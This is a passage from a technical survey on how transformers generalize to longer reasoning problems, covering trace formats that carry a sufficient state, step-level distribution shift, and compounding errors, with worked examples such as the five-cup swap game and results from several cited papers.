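Suppose a model can read only the question and the last line of its trace. That line is a sufficient state if the two together always settle what the correct next line is. Let a history $h$ be a correct trace up to some point, $\sigma(h)$ its last line and $\mathrm{next}(h)$ the line that should follow. Then for any two histories of the same question, the format must satisfy

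$$\sigma(h) = \sigma(h') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{next}(h) = \mathrm{next}(h')$$

This trace of the five-cup game breaks the rule. The question lists four swaps, and each line gives only the order of the cups:

```
swaps:  2 4,  4 5,  4 5,  1 3

A D C B E
A D C E B
A D C B E
C D A B E
```

The first and third lines are identical, but the swap of places 4 and 5 has to follow the first, and the swap of places 1 and 3 has to follow the third. A model that reads only the list and the last line therefore can't get both right. A model that sees the whole trace can still find its place by counting the lines, but then the state is spread over the whole text, and counting gets less reliable as the trace grows.

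One repair is to number the lines. In a game of three thousand swaps this adds a single item to each line, but the model must then find, say, swap 1,742 in the list. Another repair is to copy the remaining swaps into every line:

```
A D C B E   4 5,  4 5,  1 3
A D C E B   4 5,  1 3
A D C B E   1 3
C D A B E
```

The next swap is now always the first one after the cups. But in the long game, the model would have to copy about 4.5 million swaps, and it could make an error in any of them. Atom-Task used this second format, and its models did worse on long chains without the format.

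How much of the state the text must hold depends on the question. To follow one ball, a model needs only the ball's place, not the order of all five cups. In the cycle task, the current point is enough because every point has exactly one outgoing link. A search through a branching network would also need a record of the branches already tried.

### Hiding everything but the last state

An ordinary trace may contain a sufficient state in every line, but nothing in ordinary training makes the model rely on it. All the earlier lines stay visible, and the model can pick up cues from them, such as how many there are. Abbe and colleagues designed the inductive scratchpad to remove these cues. Each state is a function of the question $Q$ and the previous state only:

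$$s_i = g(Q, s_{i-1})$$

The state must also show when to stop.

One marker token separates the question from the trace, and another separates the states. While the model writes a new state, a mask hides every earlier state except the most recent. Position numbers restart after the question for each new state, so the fortieth state occupies the same positions as the second. Text before the first marker stays visible, so information that every step needs can go there once.

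The mask alone would let through some information from the hidden text, because the vectors the model computed while writing a state already draw on the state before it. In training, each state appears twice, first as text to predict and then as context for the next state, and the second copy can attend only to itself and the question. When generating text, the model has to recompute the vectors for each state it has finished. Encoding positions as distances between tokens would not have the same effect, because each new state would still be further from the question than the last.

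Abbe and colleagues tested the format on parity and addition with small transformers of about 10 million parameters, trained from scratch. For parity, they scattered the bits over a row with random gaps. Each state gives the position of a bit, its value and the parity so far:

```
_01_10_0__1_

[1] 0,0
[2] 1,1
[4] 1,0
[5] 0,0
[7] 0,0
[10] 1,1
[12] _,1
```

Positions count from 0, and the last line marks the end of the row and gives the answer. The mask leaves the other bits in the row visible, and those bits had done the most harm in the masking experiments. Writing down the position solves this, because the next step only has to find the next filled place after that position.

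After training on up to 30 bits, the models generalized well to 50, and some runs reached 55. But the row always had 60 places in both training and testing, so the models had practised reading from every position. Longer problems only added steps and left fewer gaps. The result shows that the models can repeat a step more times than in training, but not that they can search a longer text.

With similar gaps between the digits, models trained on sums of up to 10 digits could add numbers of 18 digits. A second format for addition makes retrieval almost trivial. After each column, the trace rotates both numbers by one place, so the digits to add are always the last ones. This is the sum 57 + 68:

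```
pq$57+rt$68=$mwzv|0
7pq$5+8rt$6=5$mwz|1
57pq$+68rt$=25$mw|1
125$mw
```

The letters are random filler that keeps the length constant, the dollar signs mark where each number begins, and the digit after the bar is the carry. Even the question counts as a state here, so the model no longer has access to it after the first step. In the median of ten runs, models trained on numbers of at most 4 digits could add 26-digit numbers. The runs differed considerably, and some reached 30 digits.

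Models using the rotating format trained on the shortest problems and generalized furthest beyond them, by a factor of more than six. The format is also the least natural way to write a sum. People had to design it so that the model never needs to search for a digit.

### Copying a tape with small changes

A more general format comes from the Turing machine, which changes only one cell of its tape at a time. Each tape is therefore a copy of the previous one with a small edit. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, use this as a recipe for traces. Any algorithm that a computer can run has a trace of this kind, and to write one the model mostly has to copy. In their format, a trace for 2758 + 316 looks like this:

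```
2758+316
275i+31g(1,4)
27f+3b(0,74)
2h+d(1,074)
c+^(0,3074)
3074
```

A letter stands for the digit in use, from *a* for 0 to *j* for 9. The brackets hold the carry and the result so far. Each line drops the digits marked in the previous line.

A model can copy text of any length if it finds its place by matching content rather than positions. It takes the last few tokens it has written, finds the same few in the line above, and writes whatever comes next there. This goes wrong if the same run of tokens occurs twice. In a random 100-digit number, some run of four digits repeats about a third of the time, but a run of six repeats less than 1% of the time. Hou and colleagues proved that a program in RASP, the language that describes what one pass can compute, can simulate a Turing machine in this way. A program that matches runs of $n$ tokens has a length proportional to $n$ and works for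 a number of steps exponential in $n$. The proof assumes that no run repeats and that the head never leaves the part of the tape that holds the input.

Their transformers used a position scheme that suits copying, in which some attention heads see only the last few tokens and the others see everything but get no position information. After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, the model was 98% accurate on 100-digit sums and about 97% accurate when multiplying a 100-digit number by a number of one or three digits. The researchers also trained a model to carry out gradient descent on a small regression problem, one data point at a time. After training on up to 50 data points, it was 95% accurate on 80, counting small rounding differences as correct.

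In the addition tests, the model had access to only the latest 500 tokens. For a 100-digit sum, those tokens cover between two and five lines of the trace, so each line had to carry the state forward.

Each line of the earlier scratchpads of Nye and colleagues also repeated the remaining digits, yet their models solved problems only slightly longer than those in training. The content of the lines therefore doesn't explain the difference. The position scheme is a likelier reason, since the same traces worked less well with other schemes in Hou and colleagues' comparison.

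Hou and colleagues also tried ten randomly generated Turing machines. The models predicted the next tape almost perfectly on tapes two to three times longer than those in training. This test covered only single steps, and the researchers point out that errors could build up over a full run. They describe their traces as long and cumbersome. By a rough count, a 100-digit sum takes about 16,000 tokens.

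### Giving matching tokens the same position

A format can mark where the model should look instead of copying the state into every line. Position coupling, which two groups proposed independently in 2024, gives the same position number to tokens that belong together. In a sum, for example, all the units digits share one position number and all the tens digits share another.

*Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* combines this with a trace. For parity, it uses the same running-parity trace as Anil and colleagues, and the nth bit and the nth entry of the trace share a position number. The model was nearly perfect on rows of up to 100 bits. With the same trace but either of two other position schemes, it did well only up to about 35 bits.

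For adding many numbers, each token gets two position numbers. One identifies the column, such as units or tens. The other, shown below, identifies which numbers to add. The sum is 57 + 48 + 96, and the model writes the running totals backwards, starting from zero:

```
numbers:   057  048  096
label:       1    2    3

totals:    000  750  501  102
label:       1    2    3    4
```

To get the last total, the model adds the two numbers labelled 3, which are 96 and 105, and their sum, 201, appears as 102. Without running totals, a model has to combine the units digits of all the numbers at once, so it must attend to more places as the problem grows. With running totals, it never needs more than one digit from the question, one from the trace, and the carry. Attention maps of the trained models fit this account. On sums of 11 numbers, a model without a trace attended to 11 places at once,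 whereas a model with a trace and position coupling mostly attended to two.

The training problems had at most 10 numbers of at most 10 digits. A model with two layers of two heads each reached at least 90% accuracy on every combination of count and length up to 30 numbers of 30 digits, where a correct answer requires 1,023 correct tokens in a row. A six-layer model scored 67.8% on its worst combination. Models using the same trace but other position schemes could barely add 13 numbers of 12 digits.

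These gains depend on someone knowing which tokens belong together. According to the paper, its method applies only to tasks with a well-defined structure, and the design still relies heavily on intuition. The designer also fixes the highest position number in advance, which limits the length of problems the method can handle. During training, the numbering starts at a random point so that the model learns to use every position number, including those that short problems would otherwise never reach.

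### When the wrong line gives the right answer

Huang and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer with no position information to see what happens when a model has to learn retrieval by itself. In their tasks, each stage of the chain has a name. A line such as `b = g(a)` means that applying the action *g* to the value of *a* gives the value of *b*. The problem lists all these lines, and the model writes the values one by one. After writing the value of *a*, it must find the line that applies an action to *a*, retrieve both the action and the value of *a*, and combine them. No name occurs twice in a chain, so the model can match names instead of counting lines.

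In the analysis, the network first learns from one-step problems, which contain nothing irrelevant. The feed-forward part learns to apply actions while attention is spread evenly. The attention part then learns from two-step problems, which contain one irrelevant action for any given step.

Attention concentration is the share of attention that goes to the two lines the model needs. Let $\epsilon_2$ be the share that goes elsewhere after training on two-step problems. Each irrelevant line keeps roughly the same small weight in a longer problem, but there are more of them. The share lost over $L$ steps is then at most

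$$\epsilon_L \le \frac{cL}{cL + 1/\epsilon_2}$$

for some constant $c$. If $c$ is 1 and $\epsilon_2$ is 1%, the bound is 9% for ten steps and 50% for a hundred. If $\epsilon_2$ is 0.01%, it is only 1% for a hundred. How far the model generalizes therefore depends on how sharply it learns to attend on short problems.

That depends on the actions. On a dial with six positions, where each action turns the dial by some number of places, exactly one action moves it from 2 to 5. If the model attends to a line with a different action, it gets the wrong answer, and training corrects the error. Huang and colleagues proved that in such tasks, where exactly one action links any two states, $\epsilon_2$ shrinks to the order of $d^{-c^*}$, where $d$ is the vocabulary size and $c^*$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The trained model then solves problems of every length up to the order of $d^{c^*}$, with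 an error that vanishes as $d$ grows.

Now suppose the state is the place of one ball and each action rearranges all five cups. Of the 120 possible rearrangements, 24 take the ball from place 2 to place 4. On average, about one in five lines from other steps also gives the right answer. Training doesn't penalise attention to these lines, so attention stays less focused. As the problem gets longer, the useless lines multiply and dilute attention further.

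For this case, Huang and colleagues proved that the lost share falls below a constant of less than 1%, but not that it shrinks as the vocabulary grows. Doubling the length at most doubles the lost share, so a model trained up to a given length can solve problems twice as long. They also show that the model can go further by training on its own traces. In their summary, they say that such a model generalizes only by a constant factor, but the theorem doesn't prove that it fails on problems more than twice as long.

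In the experiments, a one-layer transformer with two attention heads was trained on five-step problems. It was nearly perfect up to 160 steps on the six-position dial, but generalized much less far on the rearrangements of five objects. These tests did not use teacher forcing.

The attention patterns mostly support the explanation. When the researchers shuffled the list of actions, the models still found the right lines, so they were matching names. On problems of 10 and 20 steps, attention to the needed action weakened towards the end of the list for the rearrangements but stayed fairly even for the dial. Attention to the latest value was steadier for the rearrangements than for the dial. Huang and colleagues therefore conjecture that finding the right action is what matters most for longer problems.

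According to the theory, the difference comes from the ambiguous lines, not from computational hardness, even though following rearrangements of five objects probably needs a trace and adding up turns of a dial doesn't. If the trace gave the order of all five cups instead of one ball's place, only one rearrangement would lead from one order to the next, and the ambiguity would disappear. So a trace that records more than the question requires could make retrieval easier to learn. But this isn't enough by itself, since Wang and colleagues' language model wrote the full order after every move and still failed at 512 moves.

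### Long reasoning in short stretches of text

In mathematics or programming, nobody can say in advance what the state is. Language models that learn to reason by reinforcement learning write tens of thousands of tokens in no fixed format, and normally all of it stays visible to the model. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) limit what the model can see and let it learn what to write down.

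The model reasons in chunks of about 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, the program keeps only the question, the first hundred tokens of the reasoning (which may contain a plan), and the last 4,000 tokens. The model then writes up to 4,000 more, and the cycle repeats, so five chunks allow 24,000 tokens of reasoning. Training rewards only a correct final answer, so the model does better if the text carried over contains whatever it will need.

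The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters in this way. On competition mathematics, it matched or beat the same model trained with all 24,000 tokens in view. It also kept improving when they let it reason for longer than in training, while the ordinary version levelled off. A version with a limit of 96,000 tokens solved 49% of the problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, using 36,000 tokens on average.

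The method also saves computation. Reasoning that is ten times as long needs about ten times as much computation with chunks of fixed size, but about a hundred times as much with ordinary attention, because each token attends to all the earlier ones. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training at an average length of 96,000 tokens would take 7 months on a single H100 graphics processor with their method, compared with 27 months for ordinary training.

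Existing reasoning models could often work in chunks before any such training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model and larger ones from the same family kept most of their usual performance when they did. Ordinary reasoning text seems to repeat enough important information that the last few thousand tokens can serve as a state. This is a weaker test than the inductive scratchpad of whether the state contains everything needed to continue, because 4,000 tokens can hold a lot of information and a competition problem may rarely depend on a detail from much earlier.

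In summarized chain of thought, the model reasons for a while, summarizes what it has found so far, and continues from that summary alone. Aghajohari and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind, InftyThink, in which the model learned from a hand-made dataset that fixed the style of its summaries. Brösamle and Eckstein's 2026 theory covers both summarized and ordinary traces. Regular summaries could keep the text below the context length at which their Sudoku models failed.

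A short state is easy to find, but whatever it omits is lost. If a summary of a Sudoku search doesn't mention that a 7 in the top corner led to a contradiction, the model may try the 7 again. In the cup game, a model that sees only the swaps and its latest line can't detect a mistake in that line without replaying the game from the start. However, a short context also keeps the model's older mistakes out of the input.

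## Steps unlike those seen in training

The fourth premise is that the steps of hard problems resemble those in training. When they don't, a model can easily find the current state and still go wrong because it has never had to continue from a similar one. This difference between the states that arise in solving hard problems and those in training is a step-level distribution shift.

A long problem can produce states not seen in training even if the model makes no mistakes, as when a sum grows larger than any in the training data. The model's own errors can also produce states that no correct trace contains. Teacher forcing separates these two causes by making the model always continue from correct earlier lines. If the model still errs more often on long problems than on short ones, its earlier mistakes can't be the reason. The reason may be unfamiliar states or the longer text that the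 model has to search. Any further loss of accuracy in free-running generation comes from the model's own errors.

### Counting the states in short traces

Suppose every training game with five labelled cups starts in the order A B C D E. In a three-swap trace, the model takes a step from the starting order, from the order after one swap and from the order after two. It writes the order after the third swap but never takes a step from it.

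| Swaps in each training game | Orders from which the model takes a step | Share of all 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46 | 38% |
| 4 | 96 | 80% |
| 5 | 120 | 100% |

The 46 orders are the starting order, the 10 orders one swap away and the 35 two swaps away. Another 50 are three swaps away, and the last 24 are four away. Five-swap games therefore contain every order, and longer games cannot lead to a new one. But a model trained on three-swap games would take about 62% of its steps in a long game from orders it had never continued from in training.

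Even five-swap games cover the orders unevenly. The starting order occurs in every trace, while the rarest orders start a step in fewer than 1% of traces. With random swaps, it takes about 6,500 traces to have a 50% chance of seeing all 1,200 combinations of order and swap. Randomizing the starting order as well reduces this to about 2,000.

A running sum has no such ceiling. Suppose that each step adds an integer from −99 to 99 to the total so far. In a five-step trace, the last step starts from a sum of four numbers, which must lie between −396 and 396. After 100 additions, the sum is outside that range about half the time, and in more than four runs out of five it will have left the range at some point by then. Training on ten-step traces widens the range to ±891, but after 1,000 additions the sum is outside it about 62% of the time. The short traces also contain few examples near their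 own limits, with only about one five-step trace in 200 taking a step from a sum beyond ±300.

When the model tracks the cups, an error can produce a state that occurs in no correct trace, such as A D D E B, which has two Ds and no C. Only 120 of the 3,125 five-letter strings made from A to E are possible orders of the cups. An error in the running sum, however, usually gives another ordinary number, which is familiar to the model even though it is wrong.

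### When coverage gives a guarantee

Xiao and Liu's guarantee holds only if the set of possible cases is finite and training includes all of them. The cup game meets this condition when training uses five-swap games, but the running sum can't, because there is no largest sum. Xiao and Liu prove that when the input space is infinite, then for any number of training examples and any number *m*, some function fits all the examples but is wrong on more than *m* other inputs.

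They apply the same reasoning to choosing what to combine next. Take an expression such as (3 + 2) × (6 − (4 / 5)), evaluated using remainders after division by 7. The symbols that belong to one operation are never more than four places apart, so the 17 symbols centred on a given symbol are enough to decide whether it takes part in the next operation. A learner that had seen every possible window of 17 symbols could make this decision in an expression of any length.

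In *Generalizing Reasoning Problems to Longer Lengths*, Xiao and Liu (2025) trained a small transformer on such expressions with up to 19 symbols. It was right on every test expression, including those with up to 99 symbols. Yet the training data can't have contained all the windows, because even without brackets there are more than a trillion possible windows of 17 symbols, and training used only 12.8 million steps, each with fewer than 20 symbols. So full coverage is enough for a guarantee, but a network can succeed with far less. Unlike the digits in a running sum, which all matter, most symbols in a window presumably don't affect the decision, and the network learned to ignore them.

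A network can also be trained on every state and still not learn one step that works at all lengths. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) tests models on state-tracking tasks and uses a "sharing factor" to indicate how far a model uses a common mechanism for sequences of different lengths. Models with a high factor also worked on sequences longer than those in training, while models with a factor of 1 or less did not. Counting covered states therefore shows whether the data contain the step, but not whether the model has learned it as a single step.

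When the training states cover only some of the states in a long problem, a theory needs a measure of how much the two sets differ. Liang and colleagues include this measure as an extra term in their bound. It is the largest gap that any function in the family can have between its loss on the long problem's correct states and its loss on the training states. The term doesn't cover states that the model reaches through its own errors.

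### The correct trajectory and the model's own

*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* treats a trace as a series of questions and answers. A chain rule produces each question from the original problem and everything asked and answered so far. The model then answers it. For 7 × 26, the correct series is:

```
7 × 2       14
10 × 14     140
7 × 6       42
140 + 42    182
```

7 × 26 is new to a model trained only on such elementary calculations, but each of these four questions is of a kind it saw in training.

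Let $f$ now stand for the model's answers and $g$ for the correct ones. Let $Q_f$ be the last question when the model has answered all the earlier ones, and $Q_g$ the last question when every earlier answer was correct. If $\ell$ measures the loss and $x$ is the original problem, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(Q_f), g(x))] \le \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(Q_f), f(Q_g))]}_{\text{trajectory-mismatch risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(Q_g), g(Q_g))]}_{\text{oracle-trajectory risk}}$$

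Suppose the model answers 7 × 6 with 48. Its last question becomes 140 + 48, which it correctly answers with 188. It would also have answered 140 + 42 correctly, so the whole loss comes from trajectory mismatch. If the model instead gets the first three answers right but can't add 140 and 42, the whole loss comes from errors on the oracle trajectory.

The benefit of writing steps appears in the oracle-trajectory risk. The chain rule turns unfamiliar problems into last questions, and if these resemble the training questions, ordinary learning theory bounds the risk. But this term covers only the last question. Suppose training went no further than 10 × 9, so 10 × 14 is new. A wrong answer to 10 × 14 at an intermediate step changes the later questions and counts as trajectory mismatch, even though the model had made no earlier mistake. The two terms therefore don't correspond exactly to the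 two causes of step-level shift.

The paper's no-free-lunch theorem shows that a model whose answers are always nearly right can still have a large mismatch risk. For any small distance and any maximum loss, there is a task in which the model is within that distance of the truth on every question and would answer the last correct question perfectly, yet incurs the maximum loss. This can happen if a small change has a sudden large effect in any one of three places: the model's answers, the chain rule or the loss. For example, a calculation may apply a discount to totals of at least 100. If the model gets 99.99 instead of 100, the chain rule produces a different next question, and the rest of the trace has little to do with the correct one.

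If all three are stable, the paper bounds the damage. Let $\phi$ limit how much a change in a question can change the model's answer, relative to the size of the change, and let $\delta$ do the same for the effect of earlier questions and answers on the next question. Let $\lambda$ describe the stability of the loss, and let $d$ be the largest distance between the model's answer and the correct one on any question. For $K$ questions, the mismatch risk is at most

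$$\frac{\lambda\phi\delta}{2}\,\alpha_K\,d$$

where the amplification factor $\alpha_K$ describes how errors build up. If $\phi \ge 1$ or $\delta \le 1$, it is

$$\alpha_K = 1 + \phi\delta + (\phi\delta)^2 + \dots + (\phi\delta)^{K-2}$$

Each term is an error from one earlier answer, multiplied by $\phi\delta$ every time it passes through another question and answer. Some values show how different the outcomes are:

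| $\phi$ | $\delta$ | $\phi\delta$ | 11 questions | 21 questions | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | Bounded |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | Linear |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 113 | about 6,650 | Exponential |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 45 | about 2,590 | Exponential |

A running sum behaves like the linear case. If the total is 10 too high, it stays 10 too high, and later errors add to it. With repeated doubling, the error grows exponentially, since each step doubles it along with the number. Repeated halving keeps the error bounded.

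The last row of the table needs a more complicated formula because the errors explode there even though $\phi\delta$ is less than 1. The chain rule can build a new question directly from an earlier question, without using the model's answer to it. Each time this happens, the error grows by a factor of $\delta$ without being reduced by the model's answer.

The bound is the best possible for these quantities, but it describes the worst task rather than a typical one, and the paper doesn't test it on trained models. The paper also assumes that the chain rule is given and the number of questions is fixed, whereas a language model has to learn which question comes next as well as how to answer it.

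### How models perform when the problems shift

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, compared models that answered directly with models that wrote traces, on problems unlike those in training. They trained six-layer transformers from scratch on two tasks. In path counting, a row of zeros and ones marks places as closed or open, and the model counts the ways to reach the end in jumps of one, two or three places. The other task asks for the length of the longest rising sequence that can be picked from a list of numbers without reordering it. The researchers also fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, to recover linear equations from observed values and apply them to new ones. The two versions of this task change the numbers of variables and equations in different ways.

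| Task | Direct, familiar problems | Direct, shifted problems | Trace, familiar problems | Trace, shifted problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path counting | 83% | 21% | 100% | 81% |
| Longest rising sequence | 97% | 14% | 99.5% | 75% |
| Equations, version 1 | 39% | 2% | 100% | 95.9% |
| Equations, version 2 | 49% | 12.6% | 95% | 90.5% |

The comparison is, if anything, stricter on the traces, because the researchers also checked their intermediate results. Training the direct models on more data did not close the gap. With 10 million examples, they were nearly perfect on familiar problems but only about 30% accurate on shifted ones. Randomly removing half or more of the steps from the traces also reduced accuracy on shifted problems.

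However, these experiments don't test whether training on short problems carries over to longer ones, because the models had already trained on traces longer than those needed for the test. The path-counting models trained on rows of 20 and 40 places and were tested on rows of 30. For the rising sequences, the training lengths were 4 and 16 and the test length was 10.

Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage to this overlap. The first 30 states of a 40-step trace are the complete trace of a 30-step problem, so training on the longer traces may already include the states needed for the test. They prove that the difference between training and test data shrinks as more of these 30-step beginnings appear in training, and vanishes when all of them do.

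The observation about overlap is sound, but the theorem can't account for the results. Under the theorem, a beginning is covered only if all of it appears in training. There are about a billion possible rows of 30 zeros and ones, so even 10 million training problems would cover less than 1% of them. The models did much better than that, most likely because they had learned steps that recur in many different traces. Only the state from which the model takes a step and the next piece of input have to recur, not the whole history that led there.

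Xiao and Liu report that in 2023 Dziri and colleagues trained models on written-out multiplications of small numbers, such as 1234 × 135, and the models failed on larger ones, such as 235469 × 44562. If a trace multiplies a whole number by one digit at a time, each step with a six-digit number is new to a model that has seen only four-digit numbers. The text is longer too, so the failure alone doesn't establish which premise was at fault. Xiao and Liu also cite a 2024 analysis by Hu and colleagues, who concluded that language models do mathematics more by recalling similar cases than by following learned rules. If so, they would depend heavily on familiar steps.

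With newer trace formats, such as Turing programs, small transformers have since multiplied numbers much longer than those in training. The 2023 failure therefore reflects the particular models and traces used rather than multiplication in general.

### When the training states are too much alike

A model trained on short traces that contain every kind of step can still learn the steps badly if the states vary too little. Yin, Banerjee and Singh (2025), in *Data Shifts Hurt CoT*, studied this for parity over a secret set of coins. In a share $\rho$ of the training examples, all the coins are random. In the rest, the secret coins are either all heads or all tails, and only the others are random. In the test examples, all the coins are random.

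This skew helps a model that answers directly, because the chosen coins agree with each other more often than they would by chance, which reveals which coins were chosen. Yin and colleagues prove that when $\rho$ is less than 1 but not too small, a one-layer transformer can learn the task from a single gradient update, which isn't possible with completely random coins.

The same skew harms a model that learns from traces. The trace multiplies the chosen coins in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on until one value is left. To write each entry, the model has to learn which two earlier values to multiply. If all the chosen coins agree, every product is +1, so the data don't show which two values an entry depends on. Multiplying two signs has four possible cases, but the training data contain only the two in which the signs agree.

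Yin and colleagues prove that training always fails at this extreme, where $\rho = 0$, and that any amount of skew makes training worse. In their experiments with 128 coins, 64 of which counted, the test loss mostly rose as the skew increased.

They conclude that traces can lead to worse results than direct answers, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Their proof for direct answers doesn't cover the extreme case where traces are certain to fail, and the main experiments don't train direct models for comparison. Their direct model also has a built-in function, picked to convert the total of the chosen coins into the parity, so it only has to find the coins. The trace model likewise has the product of two signs built in. The evidence better supports the conclusion that a trace format that works well with varied data can fail with uniform data, even though every training trace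 is correct.

Wrong labels can do similar damage when they are concentrated at one step. In the theory, flipping the labels of a single step in half of the training examples makes training fail. With 64 chosen coins, that is less than 1% of the labels in the traces. This is compatible with the small effect of corrupted steps in Atom-Task, where the errors were spread at random over at most a fifth of the steps.

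### Rewriting the problem so that states recur

One way to meet the fourth premise is to choose a representation in which long problems use the same states as short ones. Each step of column addition depends only on two digits and a carry, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. A sum of 5,000 then uses the same steps as a sum of 50. With negative numbers, the model also needs to subtract and compare sizes, which it can also do digit by digit.

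A model must also be able to tell which digits belong to the step. Xiao and Liu illustrate this with 123 + 567. Adding the units gives a 0 and a carry, and the next digit is 2 + 6 + 1 = 9. The sum 12342 + 45678 also contains the pieces 123 and 567, and its first step also gives a 0 and a carry, but its next digit is 2, because 4 + 7 + 1 = 12. A model that goes by these local pieces has the same evidence in both problems, so it can't determine whether the next digit should be 9 or 2.

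Their remedy is a second line of tags under the sum:

```
123+567= $0
 I   J   K
```

The dollar sign stands for the carry. I and J mark the digits to add, and K marks where the result goes. The correct result for these three marked pieces is now 9 in a sum of any length. Xiao and Liu call such a format $(n, r)$-consistent, meaning that each symbol of the next line can be determined from at most $n$ pieces of $r$ symbols each, wherever they are in the text. Here $n$ and $r$ are both 3.

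They prove that for every format of this kind, some transformer carries out the steps correctly at every length. They don't prove that training finds it, but their experiments are encouraging:

| Task | Longest in training | Longest in the main tests | Result on longer problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 7 bits | 99 bits | 100% |
| Addition without tags | 7 digits | 20 digits | Failed |
| Addition with tags | 7 digits | 20 digits | 100% |
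| Multiplication on one line | 5 digits | 10 digits | Poor |
| Multiplication with tags | 5 digits | 10 digits | 100% |

Division with tags was perfect in all but three tests. On still longer problems, some errors appeared even in formats that met the condition.

The designer needs to know a great deal for this to work. Multiplication takes eleven lines, most of them for tags, and whoever writes them must already know a complete method for long multiplication. Xiao and Liu expect each kind of problem to need its own format. A format can be constructed automatically, but they consider the method too resource-intensive to use. They suggest that people could design formats for a limited set of basic functions and let a system combine these for harder problems, but they haven't tried this.

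Working digit by digit also doesn't remove the effect of growing numbers. A larger number has more columns, so the model has to take more steps and find its place in a longer line. The format avoids unfamiliar states but depends more on the third and sixth premises.

### Widening the range of training states

The alternative is to keep the representation and train on short problems that start from a wider range of states. If cup games start in random orders, even one-swap games contain all 1,200 cases, though the model must still practise continuing from its own lines. Zhou and colleagues trained their counting model this way.

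For the running sum, the designer has to decide how wide a range of starting sums to train on. In a run of 100 additions, no step can start from a sum beyond 9,801, so short traces that start anywhere up to that size would include every sum that could come up. There are about 3.9 million combinations of such a sum and a number to add, so in practice the model would be trained on only some of them and have to generalize to the rest. A designer who knows how the numbers are distributed can choose a much narrower range, because fewer than one run in a thousand ever goes beyond 2,000. That range would be far too small for 10,000 additions.

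This method requires knowing how long the hard problems will be and which states they lead to, but not how to write a better format. The extra labels are easy to produce as long as a step is equally easy to check from any state. For example, adding 37 to 5,000 is no harder for a person than adding it to 50. In a proof or a large program, however, nobody can draw a typical intermediate state at random. To find out what states occur after 100 steps, someone would have to work through them, or let a model do it and accept whatever states its mistakes produce.

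## How errors in single steps spread

No trained network gets every step right, even from familiar states. The fifth premise is that errors stay rare or get corrected. How rare they must be depends on the length of the problem and on how a wrong step affects later ones.

### The independent-error model

Suppose that every step is correct with the same probability $p$, whatever happened before it, and that a single error ruins the run. The chance of $t$ correct steps in a row is then $p^t$. Setting this equal to a success rate $s$ and solving for $t$ gives the horizon length:

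$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

When $p$ is close to 1, the 50% horizon is about $0.69/(1-p)$, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Such gains barely change the score on a test of single steps. Raising accuracy per step from 99.9% to 99.99% prevents only nine errors in 10,000 steps, but it lengthens the horizon from about 690 steps to about 6,900. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that slowing progress on short tests can hide fast progress on long tasks.

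### LeCun's argument and the replies

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at Meta, drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same formula. A slide he showed in 2023 was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he explains that every token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable answers. If these chances are independent, the probability that the answer stays inside the set falls exponentially with its length. He calls independence "a very strong assumption".

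Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether real systems make independent errors from which they can't recover. A commenter in the online discussion *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* answers that models sometimes correct a wrong answer after writing it, so the chance of being wrong can fall as well as rise.

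That is true, but the outcome depends on how often it happens. Suppose a correct run goes wrong with probability $e$ at each step, and a wrong run gets back on track with probability $r$. The chance of being right after $t$ steps is

$$P_t = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}(1-e-r)^t$$

With $e$ at 1% and no recovery, almost no runs are correct after 1,000 steps. If $r$ is also 1%, half are correct, and if $r$ is 10%, about 91% are. So even a small chance of recovery makes accuracy level off instead of declining exponentially. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. This assumption is too strict for a trace, where only the final answer matters and a later line can replace a wrong one.

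*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the assumption that all tokens are equally risky. In its model, $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key tokens with error rate $e_{\text{key}}$, and the rest have a much lower rate $e_{\text{non}}$:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

For example, if a text of 1,000 tokens has 50 key tokens with a 1% error rate, and the other tokens have a 0.001% error rate, the whole text is correct about 60% of the time. This reply applies better to essays than to the reduction. In the cup game, every written position is a key token, so the number of key tokens $k$ grows with the number of swaps, and accuracy again falls exponentially.

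All these arguments concern errors during generation. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that such errors are only part of the worry about planning. A model that never learned the right step, as on the path-star task, fails under the second premise no matter how well it could recover from errors.

### Compounding errors in imitation learning

Robotics researchers encountered compounding errors long before language-model researchers did. In imitation learning, a learner copies the actions of an expert, such as a person steering a car. The expert stays on the road, so recordings of their driving don't show how to get back onto it. Teacher forcing uses the same setup, with correct traces in place of the expert's recorded actions.

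Suppose the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert encounters. The chance that it has made an error by step $T$ is at most $T\epsilon$, and after its first error it may get every remaining step wrong. The expected number of wrong steps can therefore reach about $T^2\epsilon$, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The linear bound of Liang and colleagues is consistent with this because it concerns only whether the final answer is wrong, not how many steps are.

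Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which the expected number of wrong entries is

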